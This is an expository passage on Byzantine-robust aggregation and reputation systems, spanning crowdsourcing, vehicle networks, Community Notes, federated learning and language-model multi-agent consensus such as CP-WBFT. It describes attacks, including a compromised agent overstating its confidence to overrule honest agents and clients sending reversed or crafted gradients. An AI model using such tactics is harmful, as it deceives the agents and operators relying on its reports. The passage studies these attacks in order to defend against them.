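
### Crowds in which most workers are compromised

Crowdsourcing companies pay many people to label or rate items, and a manager can check a few of the items personally. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a few checks can be enough to collect almost all the good items, with at most a share ε of bad ones mixed in, even if most workers are compromised. If β is the share of items that are good and α is the share of workers who are reliable, the manager has to rate about 1/(βε²) items and each worker about 1/(βα³ε⁴), up to constants and logarithms. Neither number grows with the total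 number of workers or items.

With β = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.4, the formulas give 200 ratings for the manager, which is feasible, but more than 300,000 for each worker. It is encouraging that so little trusted work is needed, but the total number of ratings can still be large.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the honest share can be if each worker answers yes-or-no questions about r randomly chosen items. If honest workers are wrong with probability p on each item, a constant number of verified answers is enough to recover nearly all the true values whenever

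α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

With ten items per worker, just over 1 honest worker in 1,024 is enough if honest workers make no mistakes. If they make mistakes 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 357.

To see why, take p = 0. A set of r items has 2^r possible answer patterns. If the honest share exceeds 1/2^r, the correct pattern makes up more than 1/2^r of the answers for that set, whatever the compromised workers do. At least one other pattern must then make up less than 1/2^r, so the server can rule it out. Doing this for every set of r items leaves only a limited number of substantially different solutions. For example, if the server finds that the items in every pair are either both good or both bad, only two solutions remain, and one verified answer decides between them. If the honest share is exactly 1/2^r, the attacker can make all the patterns equally common, and the data become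 useless.

However, the method needs more than n^r workers, where n is now the number of items. With 100 items and r = 2, it needs more than 10,000 workers, and the honest share must exceed one quarter. With r = 10, it needs more than 10²⁰ workers.

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) uses verified answers to remove compromised workers while training a classifier. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are honest and never make mistakes. If more than 80 workers agree on a label, at least one of them is honest, so the label is correct and needs no check. Otherwise, at least 20 workers disagree with the majority. The server then requests a verified answer and removes everyone who was wrong, which is at least 20 workers whether the majority or the minority was right. After at most four checks, all 80 compromised workers are gone. They can avoid removal only by giving correct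 labels, which the server can use for training.

Zeng and Shen extend this to honest workers who sometimes make mistakes. The number of verified answers still doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, and the number of crowd labels is a constant multiple of what error-free training would require. But the honest error rate has to be below α/16 on every item, so with 80% of workers compromised, honest workers must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. People often do worse on misleading questions. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

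## Reputation learned from agreement among the agents

Zeng and Shen could remove compromised workers because each verified answer showed which workers had got it wrong. Many systems have no verified answers and base each agent's reputation weight on how well its reports agree with those of the other agents. Good weights would let a few honest agents outvote a compromised majority, but agreement produces good weights only if the honest agents already outweigh the compromised ones.

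### What weights can do

Unequal weights can protect a median but not a mean. To find the *weighted median*, the server adds up the weights of the reports, going from the lowest report to the highest, and stops at the first report where the running total reaches half of all the weight. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) proves that the result lies within the range of the honest reports whenever compromised agents hold less than half of the weight.

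At the highest honest report, the running total includes all the honest weight, which is more than half, so the weighted median cannot be higher than that report. Below the lowest honest report, the total includes only compromised weight, which is less than half, so the weighted median cannot be lower than that one.

Suppose every honest agent has weight c_h and every compromised agent has weight c_a, and let p = f/n be the compromised share. Compromised agents hold less than half of the weight if p · c_a < (1 − p) · c_h, which is the same as

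p < p* = c_h/(c_h + c_a).

With equal weights, p* is the usual one half. It rises to 0.75 when honest agents have weight 0.9 and compromised agents have weight 0.3. In the five-agent example, these weights give the honest pair 1.8 of the total 2.7. The weighted median is 10.2, and the three compromised agents cannot move it outside the range from 10.0 to 10.2, whatever they report. To tolerate 90% compromised agents, each honest agent must have more than nine times the weight of a compromised one.

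Low weights can also increase the number of attackers needed. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut's system, vehicles warn each other of accidents and blocked roads. A vehicle combines the warnings and denials it receives into a margin between −1 and 1, and a single report can move the margin by at most its weight. The vehicle acts on the margin only when it reaches 0.1 in either direction, so attackers must move it by at least 0.2 to reverse a correct decision. This takes at least four attackers if each has a trust score of 0.05. A newcomer starts with a trust score of 0.5, so a single newcomer may be enough.

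The limit of one half still applies, but to the total weight instead of the number of agents, so robustness depends on where the weights come from.

### A majority that reinforces itself

Suppose the server in the five-agent example starts with equal weights and updates them every round. It finds the weighted median, multiplies the weight of each agent within 1 of it by 1.1, and multiplies the other weights by 0.9. The first weighted median is 20.0, so the three compromised agents gain weight and the two honest ones lose it. If all five keep sending the same reports, the honest share of the weight after t rounds is

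2 · 0.9^t / (2 · 0.9^t + 3 · 1.1^t).

This share starts at 40% and falls to about 20% after five rounds and 8% after ten. A gentler update only delays the fall. With factors of 1.01 and 0.99, the share takes about 100 rounds to reach 8%.

With three honest agents and two compromised ones, the same update raises the honest agents' share of the weight from 60% to 92% in ten rounds. If only two of the five agents are honest, but they start with weights of 0.9 and the other three with 0.3, the honest share rises from 67% to 94%. Whichever group starts with more than half of the weight ends up with nearly all of it. To give an honest minority more than half of the starting weight, the server would need to know something about the agents that the reports don't contain.

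Reputation can still help against a compromised majority whose errors are uncoordinated. Suppose each of the three compromised agents independently sends a value that is equally likely to be far above or far below 10. In three rounds out of four, at least one of these values falls on each side, so the median is an honest report. The honest agents therefore gain weight on average, which makes later medians more reliable. In an experiment with scattered errors, a reputation system can thus appear to defeat a compromised majority, even though it would fail as soon as the attackers coordinated.

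### Vehicles that rate each other

Abasıkeleş-Turgut's simulations show both the benefit and the limit of learned weights. Vehicles rate one another, and a central authority lowers the credibility score of any vehicle whose ratings differ from the consensus about the vehicles it rated. The authority computes that consensus as a median weighted by the credibility scores, so the current scores affect the consensus used to update them.

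In the worst attack, the compromised vehicles deny every real hazard, rate honest vehicles 0 and rate each other 1. They can control a particular vehicle's ratings even when they are a minority overall. If 40% of vehicles are compromised and three randomly chosen vehicles rate a fourth, the chance that at least two of the three are compromised is 35%.

Weights help here because they carry over from one case to another. Compromised raters lose credibility where honest raters outnumber them, so they have less influence where they form a local majority. With 40% of vehicles compromised, replacing the weighted median with a plain one lowered the system's F1 score from 0.857 to 0.359 under this attack. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the authority expels most attackers and few honest vehicles.) The weighted median's protection relied on honest vehicles being a majority overall.

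Even with the weighted median, the authority expelled 20.7% of the honest vehicles under this attack. An earlier system called HTEMD, which discards outlying ratings and averages the rest without using past ratings, expelled 95% of the honest vehicles when only a quarter of all vehicles were compromised. That figure comes from Abasıkeleş-Turgut's own implementation of HTEMD, which did not reproduce the low trust scores for attackers that HTEMD's developers had reported, so the original may perform better.

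Abasıkeleş-Turgut also tried and rejected two changes. The first multiplied each rater's credibility by its trust score, both of which should be low for attackers. But when many vehicles were compromised, attackers had higher trust scores than honest vehicles, so using those scores made the consensus worse. The second replaced the fixed trust threshold for expulsion with one calculated from the current scores of all vehicles. The attackers changed those scores so much that the threshold fell below their own trust scores. In the worst case, the F1 score was 0.077, compared with 0.716 for the fixed threshold.

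While the consensus is honest, attackers who differ from it lose credibility, which raises p* and strengthens the protection. Once the compromised share exceeds p*, the process reverses and honest raters lose credibility. The simulations compromised at most 40% of vehicles, so they tested compromised local majorities but never a compromised majority of all vehicles.

### Sensors and networks without a server

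In sensor fusion, a fusion centre can score each sensor by how often its yes/no report matches the combined decision, and ignore sensors with low scores. Kallas compares a hard and a soft version of this method, modelling the fusion centre and the attacker as players in a game. In the main setting, 46% of sensors are compromised, and an honest sensor detects a real signal with probability 0.8 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.2.

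These numbers are close to the point where the scores reverse. If compromised sensors always send the opposite of what they observe, they are right 20% of the time and honest sensors are right 80% of the time. With 46% compromised, 52.4% of all reports are correct on average, so a majority vote in a large enough network is nearly always right, and honest sensors match it more often than compromised ones do. With 54% compromised, 47.6% of reports are correct on average. The vote is then nearly always wrong, honest sensors match it about 20% of the time, and the fusion centre isolates them first.

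Other methods promise to work without an assumed bound on the number of compromised agents. Huang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds*, propose one for agents that talk only to their neighbours and try to agree on a vector. In each round an agent does the following:

1. It takes the coordinate-wise median of its neighbours' vectors.
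2. It measures each neighbour's distance from that median, using the coordinate in which they differ most.
3. It adds this distance to the neighbour's previous total, after shrinking the old total by a fixed factor so that past behaviour gradually counts less.
4. It turns the totals into weights that add up to 1, with a function called sparsemax that sets the weights of the worst neighbours to exactly zero.
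5. It moves part of the way towards the weighted average of its neighbours.

The agent does not need to know how many of its neighbours are compromised. A neighbour whose reports stay far from the median loses all influence, so a compromised neighbour can keep some only by staying fairly close. As the honest agents converge, the attacker can deviate less and less without losing influence.

The convergence proof still assumes that every honest agent has more honest neighbours than compromised ones. This is stricter than requiring an honest majority overall, since an attacker can concentrate on the neighbours of one agent. The method can fail without this assumption. Suppose a sixth, honest agent has the five agents of the example as its neighbours. Their median is 20.0, so the two honest neighbours have distances of 10 and 9.8, and the three compromised ones have distances of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.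 If sparsemax uses these distances without rescaling, it gives both honest neighbours a weight of 0 and the compromised ones weights of about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23. The weighted average is 20.08. After one round, the honest neighbours have no influence and the sixth agent starts moving towards 20.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm no longer needs f, the number of compromised agents, as an input. This is useful when the number is small but unknown, but the limit on f still applies.

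### Weights learned together with the model

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* has the server choose the weights as part of training. It looks for model parameters θ and client weights w_i that together minimise

Σ_i w_i · f_i(θ),

where f_i is the loss that client i reports. The weights add up to 1, no weight may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be above zero. If the server sets these limits for f compromised clients in the strictest way, it must give equal weight to n − f clients and zero to the rest.

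In each round the server considers how the weights would affect the next training step. For a small step of size γ, the quantity it minimises is approximately

(weighted average of reported losses) − γ · ‖weighted average of gradients‖².

Clients therefore get more weight if they report low losses and send gradients that point in the same direction, because such gradients don't cancel when averaged. This method also rewards agreement, but the server measures it between gradients instead of between each report and a median.

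In a test on handwritten digits, 40% of the clients were compromised and sent gradients that pointed the wrong way. The compromised clients' weights quickly fell towards zero, while the honest clients' weights settled at useful levels. The method can also give honest clients unequal weights, which helps when their data differ.

The resilience theorem requires n ≥ 2f + 2. It also requires that no compromised gradient be longer than the longest honest one, which the server can approximate by shortening any gradient that exceeds a maximum length. The first condition fails, for example, when three of five clients are compromised. Under the strictest limits, the server then selects two clients. Two compromised clients can both report a loss of zero and send the same vector of the greatest allowed length. The honest pair cannot do better on the approximate objective and will ordinarily do worse,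 so the server gives all the weight to the compromised clients.

### Raters on Community Notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking programme of X, formerly Twitter. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The programme's algorithm therefore estimates where raters and notes stand on a political axis and shows only notes that people on different sides find helpful.

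After correcting for politics, the standard algorithm counts every rater equally. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add a reputation weight. They model rater i's rating of note j as

overall average + rater i's generosity + ρ_i · β_j + γ_i · δ_j + noise.

Here β_j is the note's quality, γ_i and δ_j are the political positions of the rater and the note, and ρ_i measures how strongly the rater responds to quality. The standard algorithm sets every ρ_i to 1. The new version estimates ρ_i and gives raters with a larger ρ_i more influence on β_j.

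To estimate ρ_i, the algorithm first subtracts the average, the rater's generosity and the political term from each rating. Let A_i be the sum, over all notes the rater has rated, of what remains times the note's estimated quality, and let B_i be the sum of the squared quality estimates. Then

ρ_i = max(0, A_i + λ)/(B_i + λ),

where λ is a positive constant that keeps raters with little history near 1. Someone who rates at random has an A_i near zero, so with λ = 1 and B_i = 9 their ρ_i would be about 0.1.

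A simpler method would give more weight to raters whose ratings the model predicts accurately. Goyal and colleagues found that this favours the wrong people, because strict partisans and people who call every note helpful are easier to predict than thoughtful moderates. On real data, weights based on predictability rose sharply with political extremity. Their method avoids this by rewarding only the part of a rater's behaviour that follows estimated quality.

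In tests on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard algorithm to reach the same accuracy on notes with many ratings. It also separated good raters from bad ones well in simulated data with known note quality, and it reduced the damage from coordinated attacks added to real data.

However, the quality estimates used to judge the raters come from the same raters. If compromised raters have most of the influence over those estimates, honest raters will tend to disagree with the estimates, and a large enough disagreement makes A_i + λ negative and ρ_i zero. The political term makes it harder for compromised raters to take over in this way. If they oppose everyone else on every note, the algorithm may treat the dispute as political and give neither side control. To avoid this, they would have to appear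 on both sides of the axis and still agree about quality. New accounts might help them, because the algorithm treats raters with little history as politically neutral.

Goyal and colleagues claim protection only against naive attacks and say they have not made manipulation unprofitable in general. This assessment seems right, since their method is valuable when most raters are honest but vary in attention and skill, and it cannot establish that most are honest.

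### Confidence as a weight

Language-model agents can report their confidence along with their answers. Weighting agents by confidence seems to avoid the problem with agreement, because one confident agent can overrule many unsure ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report success with this approach when six of seven agents are faulty.

Their method, CP-WBFT, measures confidence in two ways. In the first, each agent is prompted to give a confidence score from 0 to 1 with its answer. The second uses a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct from the model's internal activations as it answers. Zheng and colleagues trained the probe on answers already marked right or wrong. On test questions, the probe was 84–95% accurate, depending on the model and task.

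Each agent then compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The group's final answer is the one whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

Zheng and colleagues used ten mathematics questions and ten questions about whether a model responds appropriately to requests that may look unsafe. They ran both sets on seven network layouts, with these ranges of results:

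| Confidence measure and task | Average accuracy before exchange | Average accuracy after exchange | Group answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, mathematics | 59–70% | 69–100% | 90–100% |
| Stated, safety | 17–31% | 4–43% | 20–40% |
| Probe, mathematics | 14% | 29–100% | 100% |
| Probe, safety | 14% | 29–100% | 100% |

The six faulty agents were weaker models than the one they worked beside. The tests of stated confidence used six GPT-3.5-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini, and the tests with the probe used six Llama 3 agents and one Llama 3.1. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the weaker agents were faulty but not adversarial. They did not coordinate or lie about their confidence.

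On the mathematics questions with stated confidence, the six weak agents were supposedly faulty but usually right. Average accuracy was 59–70%, so even if the one strong agent had answered everything correctly, the weak agents would have been right 52–65% of the time. The groups did well on these questions, but stated confidence rarely led them to the right answer on the safety questions, where the weak agents were usually wrong.

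The results with the probe are more impressive, because the group chose the correct answer every time although only one agent in seven was right (14% accuracy). But Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, and picked them to create a large gap between the strong and weak models. The probe also learned from answers marked right or wrong, rather than from agreement among the agents. It needs each model's activations too. An operator who runs all seven models can read these directly, but an agent on an attacker's computer could send false ones.

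Stated confidence is much easier to fake. Suppose six honest agents give the right answer with an average confidence of 0.9, and one compromised agent gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0. CP-WBFT chooses the wrong answer because it ranks answers by average confidence first and number of supporters second. This lets a confident minority overrule the majority, whether or not that minority is honest. A simple majority vote among seven agents would tolerate three compromised agents, but here a single one changes the result.

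### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues make this objection to CP-WBFT, the method that collapsed on commonsense questions in their test with one overconfident liar. They ran the same test on 100 competition-style mathematics problems. With all seven agents connected, CP-WBFT reduced average accuracy from 52.7% to 42.3%. The liar won often enough to lower the strong honest agents' accuracy from 81% to 50%, but the weak agents still gained from hearing the strong ones and rose from 23% to 49%.

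In their alternative, called Self-Anchored Consensus, agents don't report confidence at all. The agent that receives an answer scores it:

1. Each agent answers the question, then uses its own model to score that answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives in the same way.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours, but only those that scored below its own answer.
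4. It reconsiders the question with the remaining answers and their scores in the prompt, and may keep its original answer.

The agents repeat steps 2–4 for a fixed number of rounds. The method prevents an agent from raising its own score by claiming to be sure, although the agent could still write a persuasive wrong answer. Each agent makes two extra model calls per round, so seven agents that exchange answers for three rounds need 49 calls instead of seven.

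On the mathematics problems, average accuracy barely changed, from 53.7% to 54.1%. The group's answer was correct 80% of the time, compared with 43% for CP-WBFT. The strong agents had been right 81% of the time on their own, so the method limited the attacker's influence, but the group did no better than one strong agent would have done alone.

Four of the seven agents in these tests were strong and honest, two were weak, and only one was adversarial, so the tests did not involve a compromised majority. The theory also requires unreliable agents to be a minority. It assumes that every agent has at most F unreliable neighbours and that the network is (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Even if all seven agents are connected to each other, splitting them into groups of three and four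 gives each member of the first group four neighbours outside it and each member of the second group three. F + 1 can therefore be at most 4, and F at most 3.

Receiver-side scoring could still help an honest agent beyond that limit. An agent that can check a proof has no reason to accept a wrong one because six others support it. It relies on its own ability to recognise a correct answer, which its neighbours don't control, so this isn't reputation learned from agreement. Similarly, agents 1 and 2 in the thermometer example each have their own reading near 10 and can reject reports near 20. The server has no reading of its own, and it can't adopt theirs without first knowing which agents to trust.

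## Reputation learned from an outside check

Suppose the server in the thermometer example now gets its own reading, but only after acting on the agents' reports. Its thermometer shows about 10. The reading comes too late for this round, but the server now knows that agents 1 and 2 were right and agents 3–5 were wrong, so it can adjust their weights for the next round. One reading is enough to distinguish the two explanations of the five reports, even though the honest agents are outnumbered, because the explanations predict different readings.

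An *outside check* is any information about the truth that the agents don't control. It can be a later measurement, a trusted dataset, a language model's verdict or the payoffs users receive. Reputation based on such a check doesn't need an honest majority.

### One honest agent is enough

Suppose n agents answer a yes/no question every round, the server later learns the correct answer, and at least one agent is always right. In the *halving algorithm*, the server follows the majority of the agents that have made no mistake so far, and drops every agent that turns out to be wrong. Whenever the server makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining agents were wrong, so it drops them. The agent that is always right remains, so the server makes at most log₂ n mistakes, however many rounds there are.

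With 16 agents, 15 of them compromised, the server makes at most four mistakes. If all 15 lie in the same round, they cause one mistake and the server drops them all. To cause four, they have to lie in stages, with eight lying in one round, then four, then two, then one, and the server has to break every tie the wrong way. With a million agents, only one of them honest, the limit is 19 mistakes. The theorem limits only the number of mistakes, so an attacker can still save them for rounds in which a mistake does more harm.

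Few agents are always right, and the halving algorithm would drop an honest agent after its first mistake. The *weighted majority algorithm* is more forgiving. Every agent starts with a weight of 1, the server follows the answer with more weight behind it, and afterwards it halves the weight of each agent that was wrong. If the best agent makes m mistakes, the server makes at most

2.41 · (m + log₂ n).

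The proof compares the total weight with the weight of the best agent. Whenever the server is wrong, at least half of the total weight is behind the wrong answer. The server halves that part, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. After M mistakes by the server, the total is at most n · (3/4)^M. The best agent has weight (1/2)^m after m mistakes, and this can't exceed the total. So (1/2)^m ≤ n · (3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3), where 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

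If the one honest agent among 16 is wrong ten times in 1,000 rounds, the server is wrong at most 33 times, whereas a plain majority vote could be wrong every time. The server can do better by following one agent chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the attacker can't predict the draw, the expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.39 · (m + log₂ n), where m is the number of mistakes the honest agent makes and n is the number of agents. Here that is about 19.

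The same reversal happens with the 1.1/0.9 update, which favoured the compromised majority when the server compared reports with the weighted median. If the server compares each report with the verified temperature instead, it multiplies the honest agents' weights by 1.1 and the others' by 0.9, so the honest share of the weight rises from 40% to 55% after three rounds and 83% after ten. The weighted median is 10.2 from the fourth round on. A single honest agent among 16 would need 14 rounds to outweigh the other 15.

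### Verdicts that come late, rarely or wrong

The server often has to wait to learn the correct answer. Suppose it learns each one only after it has answered nine more questions, so it can make the same mistake ten times before it drops any agent. It can run ten copies of the halving algorithm and assign the questions to them in turn. Each copy then learns the correct answer to one question before it gets the next, so it makes at most log₂ n mistakes with n agents. The total is at most 10 · log₂ n mistakes, or 40 with 16 agents.

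If verification is expensive, the server can verify a random 5% of the answers. It discovers each of its mistakes with probability 5%, and with 16 agents it can discover at most four before only reliable agents remain. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 4/0.05 = 80. The agents must not know in advance which answers the server will verify, because the compromised ones could then tell the truth on those, lie on the rest and never lose reputation.

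Wrong verdicts are more dangerous, because a single one can make the halving algorithm drop its only honest agent. Weighted majority tolerates them because it counts a wrong verdict as a mistake by the honest agent, and its bound already allows for such mistakes. Suppose k verdicts are wrong and one agent is always right. The server disagrees with the verdicts at most 2.41 · (k + log₂ n) times, and it makes at most k further mistakes by agreeing with wrong ones. For 16 agents and ten wrong verdicts, that is at most 43 mistakes.

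In the thermometer example, suppose the check gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e. Honest agents then gain on the liars at 1 − 2e times the rate they would with a perfect check. At e = 0.2 they gain 60% as fast, at e = 0.5 the weights drift at random, and above 0.5 the server rewards the liars. This method therefore also has a limit of one half, but on the check's error rate rather than the share of compromised agents.

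### Trusted data as the check in training

In federated learning, the server never receives the correct gradient, but it can keep a small set of trusted examples and test whether a client's gradient would reduce the loss on them.

Zeno, which Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta published in 2019, was an early method of this kind. The server scores each gradient by how much a step along it would lower the trusted loss, minus a penalty for the gradient's length. It then drops the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. This can work with a compromised majority, but only if b is large enough, so the server again has to guess how many clients are compromised.

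Zeno came with a convergence proof for non-convex losses, the kind that neural networks have. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Bant*, point out a mistake in it. The server draws new trusted examples every round and uses them to choose a step. The proof treats the loss on those same examples as an unbiased estimate of the true loss after the step, but the estimate is biased because the step depends on the examples.

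*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) needs no guess at the number of compromised clients. The server trains on about 100 trusted examples each round to get an update g₀ of its own, and gives client i the trust score

TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and takes the average weighted by trust scores. An update that points away from g₀ counts for nothing, and a very long one has no extra influence. A compromised client can still send an update that points mostly sideways and only slightly forwards, but its score will be low. The scores have no memory, so the server judges each update before using it and forgets the result afterwards.

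With 20% of clients compromised, FLTrust's error rate on six datasets was at most 4 percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. On handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust withstood up to 90% compromised clients. Against an attack designed for FLTrust, the error stayed near its normal level with up to 40% compromised on activity data from phones, and with up to 60% on two sets of images. For the digits, the paper gives the limit as "up to 90%" in one place and "over 40%" in another.

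Cao and colleagues also give a bound on the distance to the best model for any number of compromised clients. It assumes a strongly convex loss and clients whose data come from the same distribution as the trusted examples. The theorem can't be right as stated, so the evidence for FLTrust is its experiments. The bound shrinks by a fixed factor each round even when the learning rate is almost zero and the model hardly moves, so the theorem must be missing a condition on the learning rate. The proof also allows the combined gradient an error of twice the true gradient's length, which is enough to reverse a step.

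### Scores that can be negative

Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), in *ByGARS*, use reputation in the strict sense, with scores that carry over from round to round. In the faster of their two versions, worker i has a score q_i that starts at zero. When the worker sends a gradient h_i, the server updates the model x and the score as follows:

x ← x − γ · Σ_i q_i h_i,

q_i ← (1 − a) · q_i + a · ⟨h_i, g₀⟩.

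Here g₀ is the server's gradient on its trusted data, γ and a are step sizes, and the inner product ⟨h_i, g₀⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

The scores can become negative, which makes some attackers useful. Suppose a worker always sends −3 times its honest gradient. Its inner products are negative on average, so its score becomes negative too, and multiplying the reversed gradient by that score makes it point the right way again. This works because the reversed gradient still carries the information in the worker's data. With 250 trusted examples and eight workers that all reversed their gradients, ByGARS classified images about as accurately as it did without an attack, though the paper shows its accuracies only as curves.

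ByGARS did less well against an attack that adds a small, carefully chosen error to the average honest gradient. With four of the eight workers compromised, the faster version failed on both image datasets and the slower one lost some accuracy.

The convergence proof allows "any number" of attackers, but only if each one multiplies an honest gradient by a random number drawn from a fixed distribution, and that number has a non-zero mean for at least one worker. The loss must also be strongly convex, and the step sizes must shrink at suitable rates, with γ shrinking faster than a. A compromised agent as defined here can do far more. For instance, it can earn a high score with honest gradients and then send a reversed one, which the server weights by the old score before that score can fall.

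### Trial steps and trust scores

Bant, the method of Molodtsov and colleagues, combines memory with an immediate test. In each round the server does the following:

1. It tries a step along each worker's gradient and records θ_i, the amount by which that step lowers the trusted loss.
2. It replaces negative values of θ_i with zero and divides by the total to get shares that add up to 1.
3. It sets each worker's new weight to (1 − β) times the old weight plus β times the share.
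4. It takes a weighted step, leaving out every worker whose θ_i was not positive in this round.

Suppose three workers start with equal weights, β is 0.5, and their trial steps lower the loss by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. The shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the new weights are about 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17. The server ignores the third worker's gradient this round but leaves it some weight for later rounds, in case the bad gradient was noise.

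The convergence theorem requires at least one honest worker in every round. After T rounds, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most

(4n/(βG)) · Δ/(γT) + 6Lγσ² + 3δ₁ + 4ζ(N).

G is the smallest number of honest workers in any round, Δ is how far the trusted loss starts above its minimum, L measures how quickly its gradient can change, and σ² is the noise in honest gradients. δ₁ measures how much the honest workers' data differ, and ζ(N) is the error from having only N trusted examples. The first term is ten times as large when only one of ten workers is honest as when all ten are, so training may be slow. This term still vanishes as T grows, but the terms in δ₁ and ζ(N) remain. The theorem assumes a convex trusted loss. A variant, AutoBant, avoids this assumption by choosing the weights that minimise the trusted loss directly.

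*Bant* (2025), the longer version of the paper, gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The experiments used ten clients and 500 trusted images. In the last column, the attackers sent the average honest gradient multiplied by −0.5.

| Method | No attack | 50% send random gradients | 60% reverse their gradients | 70% send −0.5 times the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
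| Plain averaging | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Zeno | 91% | 10% | 41% | 10% |
| FLTrust | 77% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bant | 86% | 85% | 85% | 73% |
| AutoBant | 91% | 90% | 78% | 67% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods. The experimenters set Zeno to drop three gradients even when five, six or seven of the ten clients were compromised, so it had to include some bad gradients in its average. They attribute FLTrust's failure to its need for an honest majority, but its scores don't depend on one. Its developers reported good results on the same images with up to 60% of clients compromised. FLTrust should also give a reversed update a trust score of zero whenever the original would have had a positive score. The conflicting results may come from differences in the implementation or the training settings.

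Molodtsov and colleagues also trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, on recordings from five hospitals. With four hospitals compromised, Bant's G-mean was 0.946, against 0.953 without an attack. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the share of sick patients the model detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. The F1 score fell from 0.830 to 0.676, so the G-mean alone understates the damage.

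### Could the server train alone?

One objection to all these methods is that a server with data good enough to judge the agents could train on that data and ignore the agents.

*FedGreed* (2025) needs only one trusted client in each round, and notes that the server can be that client, using its own data. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, likewise need only an honest server and one honest client for their bound on the final error. If the server counts as the honest client, such a convergence guarantee holds even when every other client is compromised, so it can't be better than what the server could achieve without them.

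A newer theorem makes the comparison exact. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, replace Bant's trial step with an inner product between the worker's gradient and the server's, and compress the messages. They assume that the server's gradient ∇f₀ is close to the true one, ∇f, in the sense that

‖∇f₀ − ∇f‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁ · ‖∇f‖², with η₁ < 1.

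When η₀ is zero, the two gradients are always less than 90 degrees apart. Without compression, and with many rounds and small steps, the theorem guarantees an average squared gradient of at most 2η₀/(1 − η₁), even if only one worker is honest.

Suppose the server trains alone until its own gradient is zero. The assumption then becomes ‖∇f‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁ · ‖∇f‖², which gives ‖∇f‖² ≤ η₀/(1 − η₁). This bound is half the one guaranteed when the agents are included. Training with the agents may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't justify including them.

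The experiments do. Cao and colleagues and Shestakov and colleagues both tested a server that trained on its trusted examples alone:

| Test | Trusted examples | Compromised share | Accuracy, server alone | Accuracy with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, digits | 100 | 20% | 79% | 94–95% |
| Shestakov and colleagues, images | 100 | 60% | 28.7% | 89.4% |
| Shestakov and colleagues, images | 1,500 | 60% | 60.9% | 91.3% |

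Giving the server fifteen times as many trusted images more than doubled its accuracy when it worked alone, but added only about 2 points when it used the agents. A hundred images are far too few to train a network to recognize ten kinds of object, but they are often enough to check whether a proposed step helps. Choosing between options takes less data than learning from scratch, which is also why a few verified points are enough to pick the right answer from a list.

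Regatti and colleagues made a similar comparison when all eight workers were compromised, since their baseline then had only the trusted data to learn from. The baseline did worse than ByGARS only when the workers reversed otherwise honest gradients. Molodtsov and colleagues don't include a run with the server alone, so their tables show that Bant resists attacks but not how much the clients contribute.

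So the agents are worth including when they hold much more data than the server, or data of kinds it lacks, and when the model has too many parameters to learn from the trusted set. These experiments used known attacks, most of which produce gradients that visibly raise the trusted loss. A compromised majority could instead send gradients that improve the model on everything the trusted data cover and damage it elsewhere. The server would then again be unable to tell which of two explanations is right for whatever its data don't test.

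### Trusted data that differ from the agents' data

Trusted examples are rarely a perfect sample of what the agents see. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of this bias by drawing a growing share of the 100 trusted examples from a single class. With ten equally common classes, an unbiased sample would have about 10% from each. The table gives FLTrust's error rates with no attack and under the most damaging attack designed to raise the error when 20% of clients are compromised.

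| Trusted examples from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

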